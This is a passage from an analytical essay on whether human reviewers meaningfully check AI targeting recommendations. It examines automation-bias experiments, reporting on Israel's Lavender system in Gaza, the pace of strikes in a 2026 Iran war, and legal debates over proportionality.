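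A closer parallel is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice caused inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot shut off. The crew then stalled the aircraft and did not recognise the stall, despite warnings. Kahn and colleagues describe a concern, raised after the crash, that automation had eroded pilots' skills by leaving them fewer chances to fly in difficult conditions. They also blame the confusing number of alerts, so loss of skill was at most part of the explanation.

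Medicine has supplied more direct evidence. In a 2025 paper, Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI assistance and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may account for some of the drop. In a 2025 review cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, Natali and colleagues write that heavy reliance on decision support can also keep people from developing expertise in the first place.

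*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues that as agents built on large language models take over whole tasks, their operators become passive overseers who trust them too much and lose touch with the work. Automating junior jobs could also remove the way people become experts, and agents let people work outside their own field, where they are less able to spot mistakes. The paper describes these risks but does not measure them. They are plausible in targeting, where an analyst who has only ever confirmed the software's labels may have no independent opinion with which to challenge a wrong one.

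Language models can also give reasons for a recommendation, which may lead reviewers to trust it too readily. When Dzindolet and colleagues explained to participants why an automated aid might make mistakes, the participants trusted it more, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had. That aid was far simpler than a language model, but if the effect carries over, an analyst who asks why the software chose a target could become more confident in the recommendation without checking any of the evidence behind it.

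## Experiments on targeting decisions

Most of the evidence on automation bias comes from cockpits, hospitals and general laboratory tasks. Only a few researchers have given people a machine's advice and asked them to identify a military target or decide whether to approve a simulated strike, and their results conflict. In some experiments, participants gave up correct answers because the machine disagreed. In others, they largely ignored the machine or trusted it less than they trusted a human analyst.

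### Knowledge of AI and willingness to switch

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Sweden, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. Participants learned which features to look for, practised on five aircraft with feedback, and then judged ten more, with either seven or ten seconds for each. After most answers, they received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether that adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether the recommendation was right.

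Horowitz and Kahn also scored each participant's background in AI by combining familiarity, experience and knowledge. People with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. As background increased, the rate rose to 25% and then fell to 16%. Horowitz and Kahn compare this curve with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. They interpret it to mean that people who know nothing about AI avoid it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot can tell when to use it.

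The switching rate alone can't establish this, because it counts changes for both better and worse. Some of the people counted in the 25% were correcting their own mistakes, and a low rate could reflect good judgment or stubbornness. An appendix to the paper has better evidence. Among participants who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that replaced a wrong answer with a right one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

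The fall at the top of the curve is also based on little data. Only 25 of the 9,016 participants got full marks on both quiz questions about AI. The 16% is a fitted value, which the published coefficients give at a score of 1.0, but the highest score in the sample was about 0.9. At 0.9, the same coefficients give about 19%, almost the same as for people who knew least.

Participants who had identified none of the practice aircraft correctly also changed their answers after AI advice more often than those with a perfect score (more than 25% of the time, compared with 18%). Describing the AI as thoroughly tested persuaded mainly people who already trusted AI. For people with below-average trust, the description mattered less than their general opinion of the technology, so proof of testing may do little to persuade a sceptical analyst.

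Horowitz and Kahn thought the public was a fair stand-in for the military here, because junior personnel would do this kind of identification and they saw no reason to expect such personnel to do it differently. Their next experiment gave them a reason to expect a difference.

### Cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to identify it. Cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9% of trials (20 of 516), while civilians did so in 9.0% (143 of 1,592).

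Both percentages are misleadingly low because the totals include trials in which the AI was right and nobody could make this mistake. About half of the advice was right by design. When the researchers counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and background and attitudes to AI, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. The cadets still gave in less than half as often as the civilians, but they made only 20 such errors, so their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4.4% to 12.1%.

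The paper also reports algorithm aversion in 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the civilians'. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were much more likely to discount correct advice than to accept wrong advice. The counts don't support that conclusion. The paper describes counting only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the totals are too large for that. With five easier rounds each and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice, 236 cadets would produce about 524 trials with advice and 702 civilians about 1,560. The paper's totals are close to these, at 516 and 1,592, so they seem to include every easier trial with AI advice, even when the AI agreed with the participant.

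Kahn and colleagues counted cadets as following the AI's advice only if they switched to it. Under that definition, a cadet rejected correct advice and showed algorithm aversion even if he correctly called an aircraft friendly, got the same answer from the AI, and kept it. About 258 of the cadets' trials would have had correct advice, and the researchers coded 229 trials, nearly nine in ten, as aversion. Cadets who had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly are unlikely to have given a wrong first answer and kept it that often. Most of the trials coded as aversion probably came from cadets whose first answer was right. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

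The same counts give rough estimates of the catch rate and the false rejection rate, assuming that first answers were as accurate as in practice and that half of the advice was right. Cadets would have started with the right answer in 77% of the trials with wrong advice and given it up in about 8% of those trials, for a catch rate of about 69%. Their false rejection rate would be about 12%. For civilians the figures are roughly 34% and 38%, which would make them no better than chance at telling right advice from wrong. The civilian estimate is fragile, because slightly more accurate first answers would put the catch rate above the false rejection rate.

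The researchers suggest the cadets' training as one possible cause of the gap between the groups, but the cadets were also much better at the task. Civilians identified only 52% of the practice aircraft correctly, and guessing would have produced 50%. Someone who is close to guessing isn't clearly biased if they accept advice from a system they have been told is well tested. The gap remained after the adjustment for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

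The groups differed in other ways. All the cadets attended an American academy and 72% were men, while the civilians came from nine countries and 43% were men. The civilians answered in 2022, three years before the cadets, and chatbots made AI's mistakes much more familiar in the meantime. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising aircraft doesn't require knowledge of technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. The cadets were certainly more doubtful about AI. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, whereas civilians agreed by a margin of 27 percentage points.

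Cadets were about as reluctant to change their answers for a human analyst as for the AI, so their resistance may have had little to do with AI in particular. They switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested as when they described it as still in training. The civilians in this comparison switched about equally often in both cases. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It is sensible to rely more on an adviser described as well tested, but in the experiment those advisers were right no more often than the others.

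### Approving strikes with a replica system

*Black Box Warfare*, published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July 2026, comes closest to real target review in its participants and task. Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler built a replica of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when the expected collateral damage was high.

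*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The difference disappeared when the researchers supplied more detailed information. They found no evidence of automation bias.

These results count against the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer proposes. Shereshevsky complains that legal and ethical scholars repeat that assumption without evidence, and his experiments are a reasonable answer to them. But he also calls this a single study with "clear limitations", and comparing responses to officers and software doesn't show how well the participants reviewed targets. Suppose they approved 80% of the strikes that officers proposed and 70% of those that software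 proposed, and that both lists contained the same share of wrong targets. The gap would show that participants treated the two sources differently, but not whether the extra refusals were of wrong targets or right ones, or whether participants approved too many strikes from both sources.

It is also unclear whether the added information improved participants' judgment. They may have approved more of the software's strikes because they could now see good reasons for them, or they may have lost their aversion to the software and approved more of the bad strikes too.

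Factors other than evidence about the target may also have influenced approval. A reader of Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026) commented that, according to the paper's tables, men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. This account is second-hand, but it would fit Arkin's worry that human reviewers bring their own motives to the decision.

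*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study that compared robot and human advisers on ethical military decisions, also found distrust of machines. Participants often doubted that a robot could understand right and wrong. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Nobody advised by the robot mentioned following it blindly, but people don't always notice when they defer, as the pilots in the engine-fire simulations showed.

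### Ignoring labels in plain view

Australian researchers tested a situation closer to the last check before an attack, when a person at the weapon can see the target. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and co-authors asked 81 trainee officers to imagine operating a remote gun 500 metres from a checkpoint to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger appeared near the colleagues. Participants could aim with a mouse and shoot, or let the clip run out. Their orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

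In one set of clips the stranger held a rifle or a camera, and in the other a gun or a phone. The researchers added labels like those that computer-vision software displays. A third of the clip versions had correct labels, a third had wrong ones and a third had none. In the first round, 54 participants saw clear video, and the labels made no measurable difference. The researchers suspected the clips were too easy, so they darkened and blurred them and tested another 27 people.

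The labels had no statistically significant effect in that round either. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a longer account by the same team (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues), reports that with clear video, 78.6% of decisions were right with correct labels, 78.2% with no labels and 75.9% with wrong ones. With blurred video, participants did slightly better with wrong labels than with correct ones, which is probably chance. But a group of 27 is too small to rule out a real effect. For blurred clips of a man in military clothing with a rifle, the team's model estimated 87% correct decisions with a wrong label and 70% with none, and even that 17-point gap was not significant.

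The object in the stranger's hands mattered far more. In the clear clips, participants made the right decision about a man in military clothing an estimated 94% of the time when he had a rifle, but only 32% of the time when he had a camera. They shot the man with the camera about two-thirds of the time in the clear clips and about 80% of the time when the video was blurred. The researchers had chosen an oddly shaped camera because unfamiliar objects turn up in real operations. These estimates are for clips with a wrong label, but in the clear round a correct label made no difference. Accurate software could have saved the man with the camera if participants had paid attention to it.

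Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless conclude that participants hesitated to shoot. They report that in the clear round, participants were right 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9% of the time when they should have shot. The researchers seem to have misread their own figures. Half of the clip versions showed an armed person, so those two rates would average about 82%, but the round's overall accuracy was 77.6%. The numbers fit if 96.1% of participants' decisions to hold fire were right and 68.9% of their decisions to shoot were right. On that reading, almost a third of the people they shot were unarmed. They shot about 94% of the armed people and about 42% of the unarmed ones, which is consistent with the estimates for the camera.

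Dobos and colleagues suggest that the labels had so little influence because the briefing warned participants that labels could be wrong, and because people tend to trust what they can see for themselves. Many participants also said that they stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake, which was reasonable, since half of the labels were wrong. Their confidence in their own judgment was less justified. Most felt that they had decided correctly even when they had not, and participants were more confident with the blurred video than with the clear one.

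### Deferring when the evidence is gone

Civilian participants who could no longer see the evidence deferred most to the AI. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, presented their task as a simulated drone mission and reminded participants that a mistake could kill children. Eight greyscale images appeared for 650 milliseconds each, all with a symbol marking either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, participants answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile.

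The robot introduced itself as fallible, and its opinions were in fact random. In the first experiment, with 135 people in a laboratory, participants reversed their identification 58.3% of the time when the robot disagreed. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% on their first answers to 53.8% after disagreement. In a second experiment, with 423 people online, participants reversed their identification in 67.3% of disagreements, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. They changed their decisions about firing roughly as often as their identifications.

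The robot's appearance had little effect on how persuasive it was. A life-sized humanoid in the room was no more persuasive than the same robot on a screen. In the online experiment, a plain machine that gave its verdict as text still changed people's minds in 65% of disagreements. The text result is the most relevant to targeting software, which has no face or voice.

The participants seem to have taken care over their answers. They rated their confidence in their first answers at about 55 out of 100 on average, and they deferred to the robot more often when they were less sure. They were also less willing to change an answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian, which suggests some reluctance to kill. In the second experiment they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, which gave them a reason to defer, and the researchers gave no feedback that could have corrected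 this belief. A very alert participant might have wondered why the robot disagreed half the time, but 12 trials are not many to learn from.

Holbrook and colleagues say their task doesn't model how militaries identify targets, and they call for tests with people who have relevant expertise. Their experiment is still informative about one situation reviewers face, in which an analyst has had a brief look, is unsure, can't look again, and hears that the software disagrees.

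### Why the results differ

The experiments vary in several ways at once, so no comparison between them can isolate a single cause.

| Experiment | Participants | Own answer before advice? | Evidence available | Response to the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults | Yes | Brief view of an aircraft, partly or fully hidden features | Changed 16–25% of answers, depending on AI background |
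| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, 702 civilians | Yes | Enough visible features in the easier rounds | Switched to wrong advice in 8% (cadets) and 18% (civilians) of wrong-advice trials |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | No | Information about a proposed strike, in more or less detail | Approved fewer strikes from software than from officers |
| Dobos and colleagues | 81 Australian trainee officers | No | Video of the person, clear or blurred | No significant effect of labels |
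| Holbrook and colleagues | 135 and 423 civilians | Yes | Memory of a symbol seen for 650 milliseconds | Reversed 58% and 67% of identifications after disagreement |

The percentages in the last column have different denominators. Holbrook and colleagues counted only disagreements, while the 8% and 18% for the aircraft task include trials in which the participant and the AI were both wrong. If first answers in that task were as accurate as during practice, cadets gave up about 10% of their correct answers when the AI contradicted them, and civilians about 35%. This estimate puts the civilians closer to Holbrook's participants, but the gap is still large.

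**Access to evidence** probably explains much of that gap. The Australians could watch the stranger while they decided, and the cadets had seen the features that identified the aircraft. Holbrook's participants had only a weak memory to compare with the robot's opinion. Similarly, in the Israeli study, the source of a recommendation mattered less once participants had more information about the strike. When people can't judge the target themselves, they seem to rely on their opinion of the adviser, which can lead to deference, as with the robot, or aversion, as with the Israeli software.

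A live video feed doesn't guarantee good decisions, as the case of the man with the camera shows. The feed gave the Australians enough confidence to disregard the labels, including the correct ones. It is more useful for a military to know whether reviewers can see evidence that would expose the particular mistake, since a clear picture of an ambiguous object may only make them more confident in a wrong answer.

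**Order of judgment** has a less obvious effect. Holbrook's participants answered before hearing the advice, yet they deferred the most. Answering first should help, because it gives the reviewer an independent opinion to compare with the advice, but it is little protection if the reviewer has no confidence in that opinion. In practice, an analyst usually sees the recommendation first, with the box already drawn around the vehicle, and may never form a separate opinion. The Israeli and Australian experiments are closer to this order, and neither found that people deferred to the machine. This is somewhat reassuring, but neither experiment compared the two orders directly.

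High stakes could make people more cautious about relying on machines, and the Israeli results fit that view. But caution can favor either refusing or firing. The Israeli participants were considering strikes that might kill bystanders, and they could avoid that harm by refusing. The Australian participants were protecting colleagues from a stranger who might attack within seconds, so holding fire was also clearly dangerous. That may be why they shot so many unarmed people. A reviewer's errors may therefore depend on whether civilians or the reviewer's own side seem to be in more danger. The researchers didn't vary this within either experiment.

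**Expertise** is the other obvious difference. All three military groups resisted the machine fairly well, while Holbrook's civilians and the civilians in the aircraft task deferred more. Military education could be the reason, or the military groups may have had easier tasks or more evidence. Soldiers and civilians did the same task only in the West Point comparison, where the soldiers were students. Of the 81 Australian trainees, only four reported any combat experience. An experienced targeting officer might spot more mistakes than these participants did, or might have stopped looking for them.

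The **accuracy of the advice** may matter as much as any of these. In the aircraft, drone and Australian experiments, the advice was right about half the time or random. Participants who could do better than chance on their own would have done best to ignore it, so their refusals aren't evidence of algorithm aversion or of how they would treat good software. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest setting the accuracy at 80% in future tests. Real targeting software might be right more often than that, and participants who rarely saw it fail might follow its labels much more readily than the Australians did.

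### Long shifts, long lists and commanders

Cadets took a median of 12 minutes on the aircraft survey, and the Australian sessions lasted about 20 minutes. Participants in these two experiments and in Holbrook's made 10 to 12 decisions each. An analyst in a war may work through hundreds of recommendations over many shifts, but nobody in these experiments had time to become tired, bored or used to approving. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue is a factor in combat and that their clips were too short to produce it.

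Because sessions are short, researchers also have to make errors common. If 1% of recommendations were wrong, a participant who saw 12 of them would have only an 11% chance of seeing a mistake. To see how an analyst handled 20 mistakes at that rate, researchers would need to show them about 2,000 recommendations. Planting errors in half the trials requires far fewer recommendations, but people are most likely to stop checking when errors are rare. The cadets' catch rate of roughly 69% could therefore be much higher than it would be if errors were rare.

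The cadets received a small amount of course credit for finishing the survey, regardless of their accuracy. No commander was waiting for the participants' answers, and those who rejected a recommendation didn't have to justify it to a superior or worry about missing a daily quota. Kahn and colleagues note that a military could also cause errors by ordering its staff to trust software more than is warranted, even if no individual was inclined to do so. They suggest testing this with teams, since each participant in their experiment decided alone.

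Most of the tasks involved something a person could recognise by sight, such as a wing shape or a rifle. The results are therefore a better guide to reviewing detections than to reviewing scores for suspected fighters. The experiments also tested how people responded to advice the machine gave, and Kahn and colleagues note that their design could not detect errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the machine did not flag it. Even a reviewer who reliably rejects wrong labels might make such errors.

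*Black Box Warfare* avoids some of these problems by using military personnel and a realistic interface, but its participants were still responding to experimental scenarios. Their aversion might persist through a list of a hundred targets, or it might fade if questioning each one made them fall behind.

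## Approval under time pressure and high volume

A military can keep a rule that a person approves every target while making the review much less thorough. It can require one intelligence source instead of two, stop requiring analysts to open the raw data, or double the number of targets without adding staff. The log will still list a name and a time beside each target, and officials can still truthfully say that a human approved every strike.

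### The labour in 1,000 approvals

The work involved in reviewing 1,000 targets depends on how long an analyst spends on each.

| Time per target | Person-hours for 1,000 targets | Analysts needed to finish in one 12-hour shift |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1 |
| 3 minutes | 50 | 5 |
| 30 minutes | 500 | 42 |
| 5 hours | 5,000 | 417 |

Nobody can tell from the number of strikes in a day how long analysts spent reviewing the targets, because armed forces prepare many targets before a war. *Israel's Targeting AI*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes an Israeli directorate of several hundred people set up to build a "bank" of targets in advance. An analyst may have spent weeks on a bunker in peacetime and need only a minute on the day of the strike to confirm that nothing has changed. But there is no such earlier work on a man whom software flagged that morning, so a one-minute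 check would be the entire review.

### The 20-second check

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) described even shorter checks. According to its six intelligence sources, about two weeks into the war in Gaza the army let officers act on the names that the Lavender software marked as suspected militants, without examining the raw intelligence or asking why it had chosen them. One officer, B., said he spent 20 seconds on each name, making sure that the target was a man, because the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women. He said he had "zero added value" apart from being a stamp of approval. A source also told the magazine that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp".

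Before a strike, someone also had to locate the man and consider how many civilians might die with him, but this was done on the assumption that he was a militant. The 20-second check seems to have been short mainly because nobody required a longer one. B. handled "dozens" of names a day, and sixty such checks would take only 20 minutes, though he presumably had other work.

Listening for a woman's voice had a little value, though B. thought it had none. If 100 of 1,000 names are wrong, a woman now has the phone in 20 of those cases, and the check removes only those 20, the share of wrong names falls from 10% to about 8%. The other 80 wrong names remain. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant gave his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man, and in those cases a male voice would seem to confirm that the software was right.

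The reported error rate of about 10% comes from the army's own manual check of several hundred names. If the sample was 300 names, sampling error alone means the true rate could be roughly 7% to 13%. A bigger problem is that the check tested whether people were affiliated with Hamas, and one source was unsure where affiliation began and ended, since it might include people who had left the group or merely helped it. The check may not have tested whether the same person still had the phone. B. also said that staff lowered the score needed for a strike on days when targets ran short, and that at times a broader definition of a Hamas operative included police officers and civil defence workers. The error rate was probably higher then. Multiplying 10% by the 37,000 names on the list at its peak therefore doesn't give a count of wrongful deaths, especially as it isn't known how many of those people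 the air force attacked.

The sources also disagree about dates. The magazine dates the blanket approval to about two weeks into the war, but an officer called E. said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two. Another said the lists widened a few weeks in, when ground troops entered northern Gaza. If E. is right, the period of 20-second checks may have been short.

### The Israeli military's account

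The IDF (2024) reject these claims. In a statement from June 2024, updated in October 2026, they write that after the analyst's independent check, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the conclusion and an operational commander then decides whether to strike. They add that neither Lavender nor the Gospel can be the sole basis for a target, and that officers must weigh the military advantage against the expected civilian harm for each strike individually. In their earlier reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

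These statements set out rules but include no figures on how long analysts took, how many suggestions they rejected or how often a superior sent one back, so they can't establish that units followed the rules in October 2023. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts partly compatible. In both, software collects and sorts the data and a person approves the target, but the accounts differ on whether anyone did real analysis in between.

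Two investigations in December 2024 described more varied practice. The Washington Post reported that vetting a recommendation from Lavender or the Gospel took from three minutes to five hours. At the start of the war, the army cut the human-derived intelligence required to validate a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one, according to two people familiar with the system. A soldier said that some poorly trained troops in the Gaza division attacked people without any corroboration. Another source said that at certain times the target only had to be male. This person thought halving the intelligence work was acceptable in war, but objected that "they sometimes cut all the work".

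*Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley et al., 2024), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who had helped to vet, approve or strike targets. At least eight officers said the amount of checking varied from unit to unit. Some units confirmed a man as a militant only after hearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The military replied that this was never its policy, and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

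This later reporting supports the claim that some units did almost no checking, but not the claim that every target got 20 seconds. The confirmation is weaker than three separate investigations might suggest, because most of the sources are anonymous and the same officer may have spoken to more than one newsroom. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders can't fully judge the reported claims unless the IDF opens its systems to inspection. The three figures that would help most are not public: how many strikes relied on a Lavender listing alone, what share of recommendations analysts rejected, and how many of the people killed from those lists were fighters.

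### Orders and automation bias

The testimony from Gaza points to orders at least as much as to automation bias, which writers often cite Gaza to illustrate. B. knew that about one name in ten was wrong, and he approved the names because the army had decided that error rate was acceptable. "Mistakes were treated statistically," another source said. An officer who knows the error rate and obeys an instruction to accept it hasn't misjudged the machine. Officers can distrust a list and still approve it when ordered to, which may explain how the reports from Gaza fit with Shereshevsky's experiments, in which Israeli personnel were wary of software.

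B.'s account also shows signs of bias. He said the checks became lighter once Lavender seemed to be "getting it right" most of the time, as Parasuraman and Manzey's model predicts. He also said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that the machine's coldness "made it easier". Arkin makes a similar argument for machines that don't seek revenge, but B. was explaining why he found it easier to approve strikes that he knew would sometimes hit the wrong man.

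The rules on civilian deaths changed separately and earlier. Kingsley reports that at 1 p.m. on 7 October, hours after the Hamas-led attack began, the military leadership gave mid-ranking officers the authority to strike even the lowest-ranking fighters and to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. In previous wars in Gaza, officers often had to conclude that a strike would hurt no civilians before approving it, and the limit rarely reached ten. New York Times reporters verified the orders with officers who knew their contents, so the evidence for the looser rules is firmer than the evidence about how analysts used Lavender.

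Under the new rules, a strike could kill many civilians even when the target was correctly identified. Shaldan al-Najjar was a senior commander in Palestinian Islamic Jihad. When the air force attacked his home in 2014, it first telephoned neighbours and dropped a small warning projectile on the house, and nobody died. On 10 October 2023 it attacked without warning, killing him and 20 members of his extended family, including a two-month-old baby. A reviewer who caught every misidentification would still have approved him as a target.

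*Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) separates the use of such software into legal qualification, classification, and identification or location. With Lavender, that roughly means defining who counts as a Hamas operative, matching a particular man to that definition, and finding him. More careful matching wouldn't have helped a civil defence worker if the definition already included him, or saved al-Najjar's relatives.

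### Pressure to fill the list

Commanders also affect review by pressing for more targets. Kingsley reports that the air force got through much of its prepared target list within days, and five officers said that many of those looking for new targets were encouraged to propose a certain number each day. B. remembered superiors shouting "Bring us more targets". Another officer told +972 Magazine that he once added about 1,200 targets to a tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

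Under a quota, every refusal creates more work because staff have to find a replacement. If they have already used the strongest matches, the replacement will probably have a lower score, so an analyst who rejects ten weak names may approve ten weaker ones later that day. An officer called C. said that when someone cancelled an attack, staff moved on to the next target because there were "another 36,000 waiting".

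An analyst with doubts also needs somebody senior who will listen. Israel's signals intelligence unit traditionally let low-level analysts bypass their bosses to warn top commanders. Two former senior military leaders told The Washington Post that the unit's emphasis on technology had eroded this practice.

One of +972 Magazine's sources defended the light checks by arguing that only a senior Hamas commander justified an intelligence officer's time. That is a sensible way to ration hours, but a poor reason to approve junior targets. The army loses little by not striking a junior fighter, so officers should be readier to refuse a strike when they have doubts about him than when they have doubts about a brigade commander. If nobody has time to check him, the army can leave him off the list.

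The Conversation cites an Israeli intelligence officer who told Middle East Eye that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". Whether it was feasible depends on how long each review takes. According to The Washington Post, about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock. If all of them had worked 12 hours a day only on reviews, they could have spent half an hour on each of the 37,000 names and finished in a little over five days. At five hours per name, they would have needed more than seven weeks. They also had other duties and the names kept changing, so even the half-hour reviews would have taken longer. Waiting for the reviews would have required the army to bomb more slowly, at a time when its leaders believed that Israel's existence was at risk and feared a second invasion, this time from Lebanon.

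### The pace in Iran

O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war, the day of the Minab school strike. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. That averages one target every 86 seconds, but reviewers may have had longer for each one, because many teams work at once and staff usually draw up target lists for the opening strikes of a planned war beforehand. By July, the head of US Central Command was reportedly telling Washington that the list of designated targets in Iran was mostly exhausted.

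The pace fell after the first day. The American total of 13,000 targets in 38 days averages about 340 a day. Spending half an hour on each would take about 15 analysts working 12-hour shifts, or a little over 140 if they had to examine ten candidates for every target chosen. The United States could supply that many, so the pace alone didn't force anyone to skim.

A military that uses faster software to cut staff has less staff time for each decision. According to Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), about 20 people using Maven matched an Iraq-war cell of more than 2,000. The same study states the goal of helping a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, as quoted in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. Divided among 20 people, that rate leaves one person 72 seconds per decision. A commander who ruled on all of them personally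 would have 3.6 seconds each.

This was a goal, and many tactical decisions aren't strikes. Some people in the older cell probably did work that required little judgment, such as copying data between systems, and the study describes the manual process as prone to error. But a cell of 20 has fewer people who might know that a building changed hands last year.

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators in such campaigns have an "exceedingly small" window in which to review targets. He gave no figures, and NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* found that the lawmakers who oversee the Pentagon couldn't provide any either. CNN reported in May 2026 that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had assured senators that "humans make decisions". That could be true however little time they spend on each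 target.

### Options that never reach the screen

Time pressure also affects which choices a commander sees. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) imagines aircraft with only minutes of fuel left and software that highlights a single building. The commander can approve or reject that building, but can't compare it with the one the software ranked second and did not display. Talbert, an Army Reserve officer and data scientist, distinguishes this from automation bias, in which the person sees the alternatives but gives too much weight to the machine's recommendation.

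Suppose the highlighted building is a fuel store with eight civilians nearby, and the hidden one is a pumping station with nobody nearby. Striking either would stop the same convoy. The fuel store is a lawful target and the software has identified it correctly, so approving it doesn't lower the commander's catch rate. But Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers who can choose between objectives of similar military advantage to pick the one that endangers civilians least. A commander who sees only the fuel store can't choose the pumping station.

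Talbert describes a training exercise in which software monitoring a hotel's cameras lost track of a role-player who left by a side exit in a simple disguise, with his head lowered. The software gave that camera's feed a lower priority and promoted stronger matches from other cameras. An analyst found him by rewinding the footage and recognising his uneven walk, but only after another sensor suggested that he had left. Checking the software's top matches more carefully would not have found him.

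Human staff have always narrowed a commander's options, and short target briefs are older than AI. But a commander can ask a staff officer what else they considered, and may not think to ask software that shows one confident answer. In Israel, senior commanders reading daily intelligence reports often had no way of knowing that a recommendation came from an algorithm, according to The Washington Post. Talbert considers "The AI already checked that" one of the most dangerous phrases in an operations centre. His argument comes from experience and hypothetical cases, and he does not measure how often a better option goes unseen.

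### A larger supply of lawful targets

Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, think targeting software could make war more destructive even if it proposed only lawful targets and people reviewed each one carefully. The law doesn't require an army to strike every lawful target, and armies have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they couldn't find and attack them all. Shereshevsky gives the example of people identifying 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system generates 50 a day. An army with such a system could come much closer to striking everything the law allows.

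A reviewer who examines one target at a time can do little to limit total civilian deaths, because the proportionality rule applies to each attack separately. If 1,000 strikes are each expected to kill three civilians, and three deaths aren't excessive for any of the targets, all 1,000 pass review, with an expected total of 3,000 deaths that no reviewer had to consider. According to Kingsley, the Israeli command set an overall limit on 8 October 2023, when it capped the number of civilians its strikes could endanger at 500 a day, but it removed the cap two days later.

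Shereshevsky says this argument is theoretical. He leaves open whether an army without such software would cause much less destruction in a city war between bitter enemies. The evidence from Gaza is mixed. As the argument predicts, AI refilled the target list when the prepared one ran low, which let the bombing continue without a pause, according to two people familiar with the operation who spoke to The Washington Post. But the army had loosened its rules before the list ran out, and one of +972 Magazine's sources described strikes on evacuated high-rises purely for "deterrence", which needed little help from an algorithm. The supply of weapons also limited the bombing. According to E., the strikes on junior militants stopped mainly to save bombs.

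One remedy that Shereshevsky and Shany discuss is a presumption that a strike is illegal if software helped select the target and the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. Shereshevsky acknowledges that this might encourage the other side to place more of its fighters among civilians.

### The case for speed

Armed forces have good reasons to want faster decisions. A rocket launcher may fire and drive away within minutes, and a ship under missile attack may have only seconds. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, reports a general's statement that AI cut the time to get intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, which made American crews safer. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America told The Washington Post that the faster Israel finds and destroys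 enemy capabilities, the shorter the war will be and the fewer people will die.

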